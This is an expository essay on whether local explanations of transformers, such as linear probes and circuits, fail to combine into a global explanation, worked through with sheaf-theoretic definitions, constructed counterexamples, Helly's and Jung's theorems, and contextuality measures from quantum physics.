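# Do Local Explanations of Transformers Fail to Combine into a Global One, and How Can This Be Tested?

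## What it means for local explanations to fail to combine

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Most of its explanations are local, meaning that a researcher develops and checks each one on one kind of input. The aim is usually wider. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. It therefore matters whether local explanations can be combined into one that works on all of their inputs.

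Local explanations sometimes fail to combine into a global one. Two explanations may contradict each other, which is easy to notice. The failure is harder to notice when the explanations agree on every input where more than one applies, but no single explanation of the same simple kind covers all inputs.

### Transformers and local explanations

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The network then updates these vectors in a sequence of layers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe two main kinds of layer: multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within one position of the text, and attention layers move information between positions. The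 vectors that leave a layer are its activations. Layer $\ell$ applies a function $T_\ell$ to the activations $h_\ell$ that enter it, so $h_{\ell+1} = T_\ell(h_\ell)$. The last layer converts its input into a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all these numbers, but there are very many of them and they are unlabeled.

One way to attach a label is to use a probe, a small function, usually linear, that reads a concept from the activations $h$ as a score $v \cdot h$. To find the vector $v$, a researcher might collect one set of prompts instructing a model to be honest and another instructing it to be dishonest, record the activations, and choose the $v$ whose score best separates the two sets. This procedure uses no other kinds of input, and Sharkey and colleagues list the need for carefully chosen data among the open problems with probes.

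Circuits describe computation rather than content. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) defines them as subgraphs of the full model that explain its behaviour on specific tasks. A circuit is faithful to the degree that it reproduces the full model's performance. Researchers test this by ablating (knocking out or overwriting) parts of the model's computation. Some circuit methods are narrower still, such as the one introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, which graphs the model's computation on "prompts of interest".

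A feature dictionary is a list of directions in activation space, chosen so that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few of them and each direction ideally matches a recognisable concept. Researchers usually train one dictionary per layer on a broad sample of text. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) questions whether such a dictionary is the global explanation it appears to be. A network can represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features then interfere, and what a feature stands for may change with the context. The paper proposes treating interpretability as the problem of building a global explanation from local ones, with measurable obstacles to doing so.

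*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, to illustrate the contrast between local and global explanations. A reader can understand a small tree as a whole, and it then explains every prediction. A large tree is too much to take in, but the questions on the path from root to leaf still explain any single prediction. These path explanations do combine, but the result is the large tree, which is too big to serve as an explanation. Whether local explanations "combine" therefore depends on how big an explanation one is willing to accept, and a useful definition has to make this explicit.

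### Definitions

The následující definitions assume a fixed set of inputs. A *region* is a subset of these inputs on which someone claims that one local explanation holds. The *overlap* of two regions is the set of inputs in both. A *cover* is a collection of regions that together contain every input in the fixed set. The *explanation class* is the set of explanations a researcher will accept, such as all linear probes on one layer or all circuits of at most 50 edges.

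An explanation *holds* on a region if its error there stays within a *tolerance* $\varepsilon$. Requiring exactness would be too strict because, as Wang (2026) points out in *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability*, probes have nonzero training loss, models can be random in places, and explanations simplify by design.

Two local explanations *agree on their overlap* if they give the same value, within tolerance, for every input their regions share. Two regions are *jointly explainable* if one explanation from the class holds on all of both regions, which is a stronger condition than agreement on the shared inputs. A *global explanation* is a member of the class that holds on every region of the cover. A *gluing failure* occurs when the local explanations agree on all overlaps but no global explanation matches each of them on its region, within tolerance.

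The word "gluing" comes from sheaf theory, which studies when local data determine global data. For each region $U$, let $F(U)$ be the set of explanations that hold on it. An explanation on $U$ can be restricted to any smaller region inside $U$ by ignoring the inputs outside that region. These sets and restriction maps form a presheaf. It is a sheaf if two conditions hold. Explanations that agree on every piece of a cover must agree on the whole (separation), and explanations on the pieces that agree on all overlaps must come from one explanation on the whole (gluing). An obstruction is computed from the local explanations and, when nonzero, proves that no global explanation extends them.

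### An example with four regions

In this constructed example, inputs vary only in language and format. Language $l$ is $+1$ for English and $-1$ for French, and format $f$ is $+1$ for a statement and $-1$ for dialogue. The quantity to explain is the product $lf$, which stands for a hypothetical number inside a model that is high for English statements and French dialogue and low for the other two combinations. The explanation class contains all affine functions of $l$ and $f$, which have the form $a + bl + cf$.

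The cover has four regions: English, French, statement and dialogue. On English inputs $l = 1$, so the product equals $f$. On French inputs it equals $-f$. On statements it equals $l$, and on dialogue $-l$. All four are affine, and each fits its region with no error at all. Every input belongs to one language region and one format region, so there are four overlaps to check:

| Input | $l$ | $f$ | $lf$ | Language explanation | Format explanation |
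|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | +1 | +1 | +1 | $f = +1$ | $l = +1$ |
| English dialogue | +1 | −1 | −1 | $f = -1$ | $-l = -1$ |
| French statement | −1 | +1 | −1 | $-f = -1$ | $l = -1$ |
| French dialogue | −1 | −1 | +1 | $-f = +1$ | $-l = +1$ |

The last two columns match in every row, so the local explanations agree on all overlaps.

No single affine function $g$ fits all four rows. The values of $g$ on the first and last rows add up to $2a$, because the terms in $b$ and $c$ cancel, and the values on the two middle rows add up to $2a$ for the same reason. But the values of the product add up to $2$ on the outer rows and $-2$ on the middle rows, so $2a$ would have to equal both.

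Allowing approximate explanations does not help much. With the four cells equally weighted, least squares sets $a = b = c = 0$, since the product is uncorrelated with $l$, with $f$ and with any constant. The best affine fit is therefore wrong by 1 in every cell. Other affine functions do better on some cells, but the same cancellation shows that the errors of any affine function add up, with suitable signs, to 4, so at least one error has size 1 or more. The example is therefore a gluing failure for every tolerance below 1. At a tolerance of 1 the failure disappears only because the constant zero then counts as an explanation in every cell.

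A linear threshold cannot match even the sign of the product in all four cells, because of the cancellation above. The most it can match is three. For example, $l + f - 1$ is positive only for English statements, so it misclassifies only French dialogue. This is the exclusive-or problem, the textbook case of a function that no linear classifier computes.

No input is both English and French, so the explanations for these two regions agree trivially, as any two functions do on an empty overlap. But the two regions together contain all four cells, so they are not jointly explainable. The same is true of statement and dialogue. Each of the four overlapping pairs does have a joint explanation. For English and statement, it is $l + f - 1$, which equals $f$ on English inputs and $l$ on statements. A researcher who tested only overlapping regions would find that every pair agrees and has a joint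 explanation, and would miss the failure.

### A failure exists only relative to an explanation class

The example is easy to repair by changing what counts as an explanation, without changing the model or the inputs. If the class contains all functions $a + bl + cf + d\,lf$, then setting $d = 1$ and the other coefficients to zero fits every cell. The patchwork rule "$f$ if the text is English, $-f$ if it is French" also fits every cell, because it is the same function written as a switch.

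If the class of allowed explanations is wide enough to include the network itself, a gluing failure cannot occur, because the network is always a global account of itself, though not one a person can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model.

A network with two hidden units shows this for the product $lf$. The units have inputs $z_1 = l + f - 1$ and $z_2 = -l - f - 1$. Each unit outputs $a_i = \max(0, z_i)$, known as ReLU, and the network outputs $y = 2a_1 + 2a_2 - 1$. On an English statement, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -3$, so $y = 1$. On French dialogue, the values of $z_1$ and $z_2$ swap, and $y$ is again 1. In the two mixed cells, both units output zero, so $y = -1$. The network therefore computes $lf$ exactly, and each of its steps is affine except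 for the kink in each ReLU.

For feedforward ReLU networks, whose layers run in one direction from input to output, a recent theorem makes "global account of itself" precise. It treats every intermediate quantity in the network as an unknown, and every step of the computation as a condition that two neighbouring unknowns must satisfy. For a fixed input and a guess about which units are active, these conditions form a square system of linear equations. When the unknowns are listed in the order of the computation, the system's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is 1 and there is exactly one solution. Solving the equations from the top down repeats the network's ordinary computation, the forward pass, step by step. Only one guess about the active units matches the solution it leads to, and it is the pattern that the forward pass produces. The forward pass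 is therefore the only consistent way to extend the input to the rest of the network.

This theorem does not cover transformers, because their skip connections add a layer's input back to its output, which breaks the square system, and their attention layers multiply activations by one another. The theorem also concerns a different kind of locality. It combines the steps of one computation on one input, whereas a gluing failure concerns explanations on different sets of inputs. Wang (2026), in *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, calls these graph locality and data locality and expects them to need different mathematical structures.

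A class can also be too small. If it contains only constants, no member fits the English region, where the product takes both values, so there are no local explanations to glue. Gluing failures occur between these extremes, when the class can explain each region separately but not all of them together.

That gives experimenters a reason to fix the class before they look for a global explanation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study causal abstraction, the practice of showing that a network implements some simpler algorithm. The researcher fits an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, then replaces part of the activations with values from another input and tests whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most work restricts the map to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues prove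 that without any restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, one can map any network to any algorithm. On a task of picking the right one of two names to finish a sentence, their non-linear maps passed the test 100% of the time even for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Finding a global explanation in a class that rich is therefore no evidence that local explanations fit together.

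A more encouraging result in the same paper is that the map needed for a perfect score became less complex as training went on. So the size of the class of maps is informative even when success alone is not, and a gluing test is more useful if it reports how large the class must be for the failure to disappear.

A researcher can remove this kind of failure by accepting longer explanations, so the failure is partly a fact about the researcher. Wang treats the choice of an interpretable interface, which he calls the judge, as the central design decision, and different judges lead to different answers about gluing. But researchers often can't choose freely. Someone who monitors a model with a linear probe has already restricted the class of explanations to linear ones, and a probe built from English data may then be useless on French. Once the class is fixed, it is a fact about the model that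 a quantity is simple on each region but not on their union.

### Disagreement and non-uniqueness

Gluing failure is easy to confuse with plain disagreement. Suppose a probe fitted to statements comes out as $-l$ instead of $l$, so that on English statements it gives $-1$ where the English probe gives $+1$. One of the probes is wrong, so there is no need to search for a global explanation. More generally, if two explanations each stay within $\varepsilon$ of the same measured quantity, they differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on any input they share. A larger gap proves that at least one of them does not hold where its author claims.

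It is less clear whether circuits fail to combine. Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's faithfulness score is highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model, so two circuits may look incompatible only because two teams ablated differently.

Some papers add to the confusion by describing disagreement between local pieces as a failure to glue. In *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026), the pieces of a representation "do not glue" when the version fitted to old observations and the version fitted to new ones disagree where they overlap. *SEAM* (2026), a method for auditing scientific models region by region, counts a family of local explanations as admissible when neighbours agree on every overlap, and reports any mismatch as a defect. The product example passes both criteria.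 Checking only for agreement is reasonable if a set of agreeing pieces already counts as the global description, but it is not enough when the global explanation has to come from a restricted class.

The opposite problem is that more than one explanation can fit the same region. On English inputs $l$ is always 1, so $f$, $l + f - 1$ and $3l + f - 3$ are the same function there, and English data cannot distinguish them. In general, the English explanation has the form $f + t(l - 1)$ for any number $t$, and the statement explanation has the form $l + u(f - 1)$ for any number $u$. With $t = u = 1$, both become $l + f - 1$, the joint explanation found above. This freedom is what allows explanations of overlapping regions to combine. It does not help with English and French, because every version of the English explanation has coefficient $+1$ on $f$ and every version of the French one has $-1$,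 so no formula belongs to both families.

Different weights are no evidence of a gluing failure until one has checked that no single set of weights does as well on each region as that region's own probe. The weights of the first two probes, $f$ and $l$, point in unrelated directions, so someone who compared only the weights might wrongly report that English and statements need different explanations.

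Explanations of whole networks can also be non-unique. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and others showing that many algorithms can align with the same network. In sheaf terms, separation is the uniqueness condition and gluing is the existence condition, and one can hold without the other. In *Presheaves of Explanations on Categories of Systems*, Wang (2026) lists definitions of "the same explanation" for which each combination of the two conditions holding or failing occurs, but warns that small changes to the definitions alter the results.

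### Existence and frequency

The question in this form comes from Paul Wang, a researcher at Sorbonne Université. His theorems and counterexamples show that gluing can fail for abstract systems. He ended his April 2026 seminar talk by asking, "How often does this happen in real models?" Theory cannot answer this, and he suggests experiments on transformers.

There is some reason to expect that local explanations fail to combine. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so the explanation "this neuron detects X" works on texts about X and fails elsewhere. Wang notes that this resembles a gluing failure but has a different mechanism. The resemblance is also incomplete, because the neuron's two explanations may disagree on a text that contains both concepts.

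Wang's question has two parts that call for different evidence. The first is whether any trained transformer has a gluing failure for a class of explanations that researchers use. A single well-controlled case would settle this, provided nobody built the failure in on purpose. The second is how common such failures are, and a rate means little until someone states which quantities, covers and classes it refers to. In the product example, two of the six pairs of regions have no joint explanation, so the failure rate is one in three. If only the four pairs that share inputs are counted, the rate is zero.

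## What theory predicts about when explanations fail to combine

Most of the theory about combining local explanations comes from a March 2026 paper by Wang. The paper proves that local explanations always combine under certain conditions, and it constructs cases in which they don't. Wang states his results in terms of category theory, but he notes that the ones relevant to interpretability can be proved directly using topology, combinatorics and convex geometry.

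### Systems, judges and explanations

Wang represents a network, or a part of one, as a machine that works in steps. At each step, the machine receives an input, produces an output and moves from its current state to a new one. For a transformer, he suggests taking the activations at one layer as the state, so that one step leads to the activations at the next layer. A region can restrict the states as well as the inputs.

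The researcher then chooses a judge, which is a pair of functions $j_I$ and $j_O$ that assign each input an interpretable description and each output an interpretable value, respectively. For example, $j_I$ could map a film review to a sentiment score, and $j_O$ could map the model's output to a score for how strongly it recommends the film.

An explanation is a second machine, usually a simpler one, whose inputs are descriptions and whose outputs are interpretable values. It comes with a translation $\psi$ that maps each state of the original machine to a state of the explanation. Running the original machine for one step and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the explanation for one step.

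The simplest explanations, which Wang calls stateless, have a single state. A stateless explanation is a function $g$ from descriptions to interpretable values. It is exact on a region when $g(j_I(i)) = j_O(f(i))$ for every input $i$ in the region, where $f(i)$ is the model's output on $i$.

### When two explanations count as the same

Whether two local explanations agree on an overlap depends on what counts as "the same explanation" there. Wang compares four answers:

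| Two explanations count as the same if they | Is the global explanation unique? | Do agreeing local explanations always combine? |
|---|---|---|
| are identical, internal states included | Yes | Yes |
| share a common core of states and transitions | No | Yes |
| give the same outputs for every sequence of descriptions | Yes | No |
| give the same outputs for every sequence of descriptions that occur in the region | Guaranteed only if every region contains every description | Not in general |

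The two questions in the table are the separation and gluing conditions of sheaf theory.

The top row, identity, is too strict to be useful, because it counts two explanations as different if one has an extra state that never affects anything. The second row is still strict. Suppose one explanation cycles through three states and another through six, and both always output the same constant. Their predictions are identical, but Wang shows that they share no common core.

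The third row compares only predictions, and Wang considers it the natural choice for interpretability. Uniqueness is easy to prove because every state belongs to some region, so two explanations that make the same predictions from every state in every region make the same predictions everywhere. But agreement on an overlap is a weaker condition here, and it no longer guarantees a global explanation.

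In the last row, uniqueness can fail too. For example, a cover might have one region where the machine receives only input $a$ and another where it receives only $b$. Two explanations can agree on all sequences of $a$'s and all sequences of $b$'s and still differ on $a$ followed by $b$. Similarly, someone who studied a model only on purely English and purely French texts would have no evidence about texts that switch language halfway.

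### A failure in a machine with four states

To prove the "No" in the third row, Wang constructs a machine with four states and two inputs:

| State | On input $a$ | On input $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | outputs 0, stays in $s_0$ | outputs 0, moves to $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | outputs 1, stays in $s_1$ | outputs 1, stays in $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | outputs 1, moves to $s_1$ | outputs 1, moves to $s_1$ |
| $s_3$ | outputs 1, stays in $s_3$ | outputs 1, moves to $s_2$ |

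The judge leaves the outputs unchanged but gives the inputs $a$ and $b$ the same description, so an explanation cannot distinguish them. The cover has a left region $\{s_0, s_1, s_2\}$ and a right region $\{s_1, s_2, s_3\}$, which overlap in $\{s_1, s_2\}$.

The explanation for the right region has a single state $q$ and outputs 1 forever. This is correct because all three states in that region output 1 and lead only to states in the same region.

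The explanation for the left region has two states: $p_0$, which outputs 0 forever, and $p_1$, which outputs 1 forever. As starting states, $s_0$ translates to $p_0$, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ translate to $p_1$. The machine steps from $s_0$ to either $s_0$ or $s_2$, depending on the input, but the explanation receives the same description in both cases and stays in $p_0$. So $p_0$ has to stand for both $s_0$ and $s_2$ as resulting states. Wang's definition allows $s_2$ to translate to $p_1$ as a starting state and to $p_0$ as a resulting state, because $\psi$ consists of a separate map for each role.

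The two explanations agree on the overlap. From $s_1$ or $s_2$ as a starting state, both predict 1 forever.

But no global explanation matches both. For the reason just given, a global explanation must translate $s_0$ and $s_2$, the two possible results of a step from $s_0$, to the same state. It must also translate $s_3$ and $s_2$, the two possible results of a step from $s_3$, to the same state. So as resulting states, all three translate to a single state $p$. To match the left explanation, the predictions from $s_0$ must be 0 forever, so $p$ must output 0 forever. To match the right one, the predictions from $s_3$ must be 1 forever, so $p$ must output 1 forever.

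The problem is that $s_2$ has two translations. If the machine starts in $s_0$ and receives $b$ twice, it outputs 0, moves to $s_2$, and outputs 1. The left explanation predicts 0 both times. It gets every step right when the steps are taken individually but can be wrong about two in a row, and most researchers would not call that an explanation of the machine.

The obvious repair is to require that each state have the same translation whether a step starts or ends there. The left region then has no local explanation. The step from $s_0$ forces $s_0$ and $s_2$ to share a translation, but $s_0$ outputs 0 and $s_2$ outputs 1, and one state of the explanation cannot give two outputs for the same description. Adding more states does not help. The counterexample no longer works, because it needs a local explanation of the left region to glue.

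Even if the double translation is allowed, the failure depends on which left explanation one starts from. Another possible explanation has a state $u$, which outputs 0 and moves to $v$, and a state $v$, which outputs 1 forever. When translating starting states, $s_0$ becomes $u$ and the other three states become $v$. When translating resulting states, all four become $v$. Checking the table's eight entries confirms that this satisfies Wang's definition on the whole machine. It matches the right explanation but replaces the left one with another that is equally valid by his definition. A researcher who searched for a global explanation from scratch would find it.

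This limits what the counterexample implies about transformers. Each layer's output vector is the next layer's input, so an explanation that follows the computation through several layers must translate that vector in only one way. The double translation does no harm in an explanation of a single layer, because the contradiction arises only in predictions about later steps, which in that case describe nothing in the model. The counterexample proves that agreement on starting states is too weak a test, but it gives little reason to expect the same failure in a trained network.

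### Inputs that share a description

Wang's result about stateless explanations is more relevant to experiments. It concerns the fibres of $j_I$, each of which is the set of all inputs with a given description.

Suppose the inputs are film reviews in English and French, and the judge describes each review only by a sentiment score $t$ between $-1$ and $1$. The quantity to explain is always 0 for English reviews. For French reviews, it is $1 - 2|t|$ when $|t| < 1/2$ and 0 otherwise, so it peaks at 1 for neutral reviews. One region contains all English reviews and the French ones with $|t| > 1/2$. The other contains all French reviews and the English ones with $|t| > 1/2$.

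Each region has an exact explanation that uses only the score, namely the constant 0 for the first region and the bump-shaped function for the second. The regions overlap on the reviews with $|t| > 1/2$, where both explanations give 0. But no global explanation can use only the score, because at a score of 0 it would have to give 0 for English reviews and 1 for French ones.

The failure is possible because neutral reviews form two separate groups. If they formed a continuous range from English to French, any open regions covering that range would have to overlap. The local explanations would agree in those overlaps, which would force the same value from one end to the other. Wang generalises this by proving that, for stateless explanations compared only on descriptions that occur in the region, gluing always works if and only if no fibre is "robustly disconnected". A fibre is robustly disconnected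 if two disjoint open sets each contain part of it and together contain every input whose description is the same or nearly the same. On a compact input space, which his proof uses, every disconnected fibre is robustly disconnected.

The theorem applies to continuous spaces that exclude pathological sets such as Cantor sets, but an experiment uses a finite list of prompts with no continuous path between them. Any two prompts with the same description can end up in different regions, so the condition on fibres is of little direct use. A simpler condition is that every description that occurs in two regions also occurs in their overlap. When this holds, exact stateless explanations that agree on overlaps always combine. The global explanation assigns each description the value it has in any region where it occurs. The reviews do not meet this condition because neutral scores occur in both regions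 but not in the overlap.

In this theory, $g$ can be any function of the description. The theory therefore predicts no failure in the four-region product example, where explanations fail to combine only under the restriction to affine functions.

### Approximate explanations

Wang also studies stateless explanations that are correct only to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The interpretable values are now points in $d$-dimensional space, and $g(j_I(i))$ must lie within distance $\varepsilon$ of $j_O(f(i))$ for every input $i$ in the region.

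This condition applies to each description separately. For a given description, the targets are the interpretable values of all inputs with that description. The explanation must assign the description a single point within $\varepsilon$ of every target. In each region, the allowed points are the intersection of the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ centred on that region's targets, and a global explanation requires a point that is allowed in all regions.

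At $\varepsilon = 0$ each ball is a single point, so if every pair of regions has a joint explanation, all targets are equal and a global explanation exists. With exact explanations, it is therefore enough to check pairs.

When $\varepsilon$ is above 0, checking pairs of regions may not be enough to guarantee a joint explanation. An intersection of balls is convex, so Helly's theorem applies. Given a finite family of at least $d+1$ convex sets in $d$ dimensions, if every $d+1$ of them share a point, then all of them do. Wang concludes that if every $d+1$ regions have a joint explanation within $\varepsilon$, so do all regions together. For one-dimensional outputs, checking pairs is still enough.

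He shows with an equilateral triangle that one cannot check fewer. Take three inputs with the same description and outputs $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(1,\sqrt{3})$, the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. Each input is its own region. For any two of them, the best choice is the midpoint between their outputs, which is at distance 1 from each. For all three, the best choice is the centre of the triangle, $(1, 1/\sqrt{3})$, whose distance from each corner is

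$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} = \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.155.$$

At any tolerance of at least 1 but less than 1.155, every pair of regions has a joint explanation, but the three regions together do not.

The result concerns whether one explanation can fit several regions jointly, not whether local explanations agree where regions overlap. In the triangle, the regions share no inputs. Wang notes that a function within $\varepsilon$ on every region is also within $\varepsilon$ on their union, so identical local explanations always combine into a global one in this setting. In practice, a researcher needs to know how many regions to fit jointly before concluding that a global fit exists.

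The number of regions that must be checked together depends on the kind of output. A hard classifier outputs one of $k$ labels, and two labels either match or don't, so checking pairs is enough for any number of classes. A soft classifier outputs a probability for each class. These probabilities add up to 1, so the possible outputs form a space of dimension $k-1$, and Wang's bound is $k$ regions at a time. Checking pairs is therefore still enough with two classes, but with three it can miss a failure. For a language model's next-token probabilities, $k$ is the size of the vocabulary, and checking that many regions together is infeasible.

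### How large can a missed failure be?

Wang's result gives the number of regions to check but not the error that a pairwise check could miss. A theorem that Heinrich Jung proved in 1901 bounds that error. Wang's calculations for the triangle use the Chebyshev radius, which is the radius of the smallest ball that encloses a set (Vrahatis, 2024, *Towards the Mathematical Foundation of the Minimum Enclosing Ball and Related Problems*). Jung found the best possible upper bound on this radius for a set of given diameter (the largest distance between any two of its points). For any bounded set in $d$ dimensions, the radius is at most $\sqrt{d/(2d+2)}$ times the diameter (Corsten and Frankl, 2017, *A note on diameter-Ramsey sets*).

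Suppose that every pair of regions has a joint explanation within $\varepsilon$. For any description, two targets are then both within $\varepsilon$ of some common point, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The set of all targets therefore has diameter at most $2\varepsilon$, and by Jung's theorem it fits in a ball of radius

$$2\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{2d+2}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2d}{d+1}}.$$

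The centre of that ball is a valid choice for the global explanation. So if all pairs can be reconciled at tolerance $\varepsilon$, all regions can be reconciled at this slightly larger tolerance:

| Output dimension $d$ | Regions to check together | Largest tolerance needed for all regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $1.000\,\varepsilon$ |
| 2 | 3 | $1.155\,\varepsilon$ |
| 3 | 4 | $1.225\,\varepsilon$ |
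| 10 | 11 | $1.348\,\varepsilon$ |
| 100 | 101 | $1.407\,\varepsilon$ |

The triangle attains the bound for $d = 2$. The factor stays below $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, however many dimensions the output has, so pairwise checks are also useful for next-token probabilities, where Helly's theorem involves too many regions to check.

Failures that pairwise checks miss are therefore small. If every pair of regions fits within 0.100 on a two-dimensional output, all regions together fit within 0.116. Detecting such a failure in an experiment requires distinguishing these two numbers, which is hard because each is a maximum over inputs and can depend on a single unusual prompt.

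The choice of distance measure also matters. The factors above hold for Euclidean distance. If the error is instead the largest error in any single coordinate, and the outputs can be any point in $d$-dimensional space, the balls become boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If every two of these boxes overlap, they all share a point, so checking pairs is enough in every dimension. The triangle's failure window disappears under this measure, although the model and its outputs are the same.

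The bound applies only to what a pairwise check can miss. The error of a joint explanation for two regions can be arbitrarily large compared with the two local errors. In the review example, both local errors are 0, but the joint error is at least one half.

The bound also does not hold when the explanation class is restricted, as it is for linear probes, because Jung's argument requires that the explanation's value for each description can be set independently. Helly's theorem still applies, but to the probe's coefficients instead of its outputs. The coefficients that keep a linear probe within $\varepsilon$ on a region form a convex set, so with $m$ coefficients one may have to check $m+1$ regions together. For a probe with 1,000 weights and a constant, that is 1,002 regions. In the product example, if each combination of language and format is its own region, some affine function fits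 any three of the four regions exactly, but every affine function is off by at least 1 in at least one of the four. A large failure can therefore pass every pairwise check only if the class of explanations is restricted, as it is for linear probes and small circuits.

### Limits of the theory

Wang's tolerance is a worst-case error, which he notes is a stricter requirement than the average accuracy researchers usually report. A probe with high average accuracy can still have large errors on a few inputs, and his result then doesn't apply to it at a small $\varepsilon$. The derivation would fail if the maximum were replaced with an average, because small errors on some descriptions could offset a large error on another, and the descriptions would no longer be separate problems.

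The results on approximate explanations are also limited to stateless ones. For explanations with several states, Wang expects at most $d+1$ regions per state to be enough, at least when the translation keeps all the original states distinct, but he leaves a full analysis to future work. He also warned in his seminar talk that the global explanation from Helly's theorem need not be continuous. The theorem guarantees a suitable value for each description, but similar descriptions could get quite different values.

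Experimenters would benefit from a single number that measures how badly a set of explanations fails to combine. Wang discusses cohomology, a tool from topology that detects such failures in related problems, including probability tables without a joint distribution. He does not define a version that compares the predictions of explanations, because the usual theory needs data that can be added and subtracted, and explanations can't be.

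Wang calls the number of regions that one must check together a "concrete, testable prediction", but the paper contains no experiments. By July 2026 he had put most of this work on hold to study how to verify claims about AI training runs, according to *AI evaluation*, a page on his website.

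## Failures that appear only around a loop of regions

The probability tables that Wang mentions can fail to combine only if the regions include a closed loop. Each region's table is consistent with its neighbours' tables, but following these matches around the loop leads to a contradiction. A similar failure can occur when researchers match feature directions from one region to the next around a loop.

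### Three features that are always opposite

Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be three yes/no features that nobody ever observes together. One context shows $A$ and $B$, another $B$ and $C$, and a third $C$ and $A$. For example, the features could be a language model's answers to three questions, where each prompt contains only two of them. In every context the two answers are opposite, and both orders are equally likely:

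| Context | yes, yes | yes, no | no, yes | no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $B$, $C$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $C$, $A$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The tables are consistent, because each feature is "yes" half the time in both of its contexts. But no joint distribution of $A$, $B$ and $C$ produces them. Each feature has only two possible values, so at least two of the three must be equal, and every table gives zero probability to its two features being equal.

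A context here corresponds to a region, and its table is the local explanation. Two tables agree on their overlap if they give the same frequencies for any feature they share. A global explanation is a joint distribution. Contexts differ from regions in that they overlap in features rather than inputs.

Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, developed the general theory for quantum physics, where certain measurements cannot be performed together. Physicists call consistent tables contextual if they have no joint distribution. The test uses a matrix $M$ with a row for each table entry and a column for each complete assignment of values to the features. An entry of $M$ is 1 if the column's assignment produces the row's outcome, and 0 otherwise. Let $v$ be the list of table entries. A joint distribution exists exactly when $Md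 = v$ has a solution $d$ with no negative entries. For the three features, $M$ has 12 rows and 8 columns.

The ban on negative entries is essential because, as Abramsky and Brandenburger prove, every consistent set of tables has a solution if negative probabilities are allowed. In this example, one solution gives $-1/4$ to "all yes" and to "all no", and $+1/4$ to each of the other six assignments. These numbers add up to 1 and reproduce all 12 table entries, so a program that only solved the linear equations would miss the failure.

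### The contextual fraction

Real tables are noisy, so it helps to know how badly they fail. Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017), in *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, measure how much of the tables a joint distribution can account for. They give each complete assignment a weight, collect the weights in a vector $b$, and solve a linear program:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_g b_g \quad \text{subject to } Mb \le v,\; b \ge 0.$$

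The assignments that produce an outcome cannot have more total weight than that outcome's probability in the table. The contextual fraction is 1 minus the largest total weight that all assignments together can have under this constraint. It is 0 if a joint distribution exists and 1 if no part of the tables has a joint explanation.

In the triangle, each of the eight assignments produces at least one outcome with probability zero. Each assignment must therefore have weight zero, so the contextual fraction is 1.

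Suppose instead that each pair is opposite only with probability $p$, with "yes, no" and "no, yes" still equally likely and the same for the two equal outcomes. The six equal outcomes (two per context) now have probability $(1-p)/2$ each, or $3(1-p)$ in total. Every assignment produces at least one of them, so the total weight is at most $3(1-p)$. For $p \ge 2/3$, one can reach this limit by giving weight $(1-p)/2$ to each of the six assignments that contain both a "yes" and a "no". The contextual fraction is then

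$$1 - 3(1-p) = 3p - 2.$$

It is 0.7 if the features in each pair are opposite 90% of the time, 0.4 at 80%, and 0 at two thirds or below. Pairs of the three features can therefore often be opposite without any failure.

The same number follows from an inequality. Under a joint distribution, at most two of the three pairs can be opposite at once, so the three probabilities of being opposite add up to at most 2. In the tables they add up to $3p$, which exceeds this bound by $3p - 2$. The sum can't exceed 3, so the largest possible violation is 1, and $3p - 2$ is also the violation as a fraction of that maximum. Abramsky and colleagues prove that the contextual fraction always equals the largest violation measured this way. Solving the dual linear program yields the inequality, so an experimenter can see which outcomes cause the failure. According to *Graph Approach to Extended Contextuality*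 (2019), only one of the basic inequalities can fail at a time for features in a ring, so the inequality that fails determines the fraction.

*ConteXtuAlity* (Vallée, 2026) presents a Python package for these calculations and tries it on published data from a quantum experiment with five yes/no measurements in a ring. The contextual fraction is 0.447. However, the experimenters had implemented one of the measurements differently in its two contexts. Counting the two versions as separate measurements opens the ring into a chain and lowers the fraction to 0.065. This remainder equals the signalling fraction, which measures how far the tables are from being consistent. Most of the failure therefore depends on the assumption that two different procedures measure the same thing. Interpretability researchers make a similar assumption whenever they give features from two contexts the same name.

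### Why a chain cannot fail

Suppose that only the contexts $\{A, B\}$ and $\{B, C\}$ exist. If their tables agree on the frequencies of $B$, one can always join them:

$$P(a,b,c) = \frac{P(a,b)\,P(b,c)}{P(b)}.$$

This makes $A$ and $C$ independent given $B$ and reproduces both tables. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) describes it as the simplest case of Nikolai Vorob'ev's 1962 theorem, which identifies the covers on which consistent tables always have a joint distribution.

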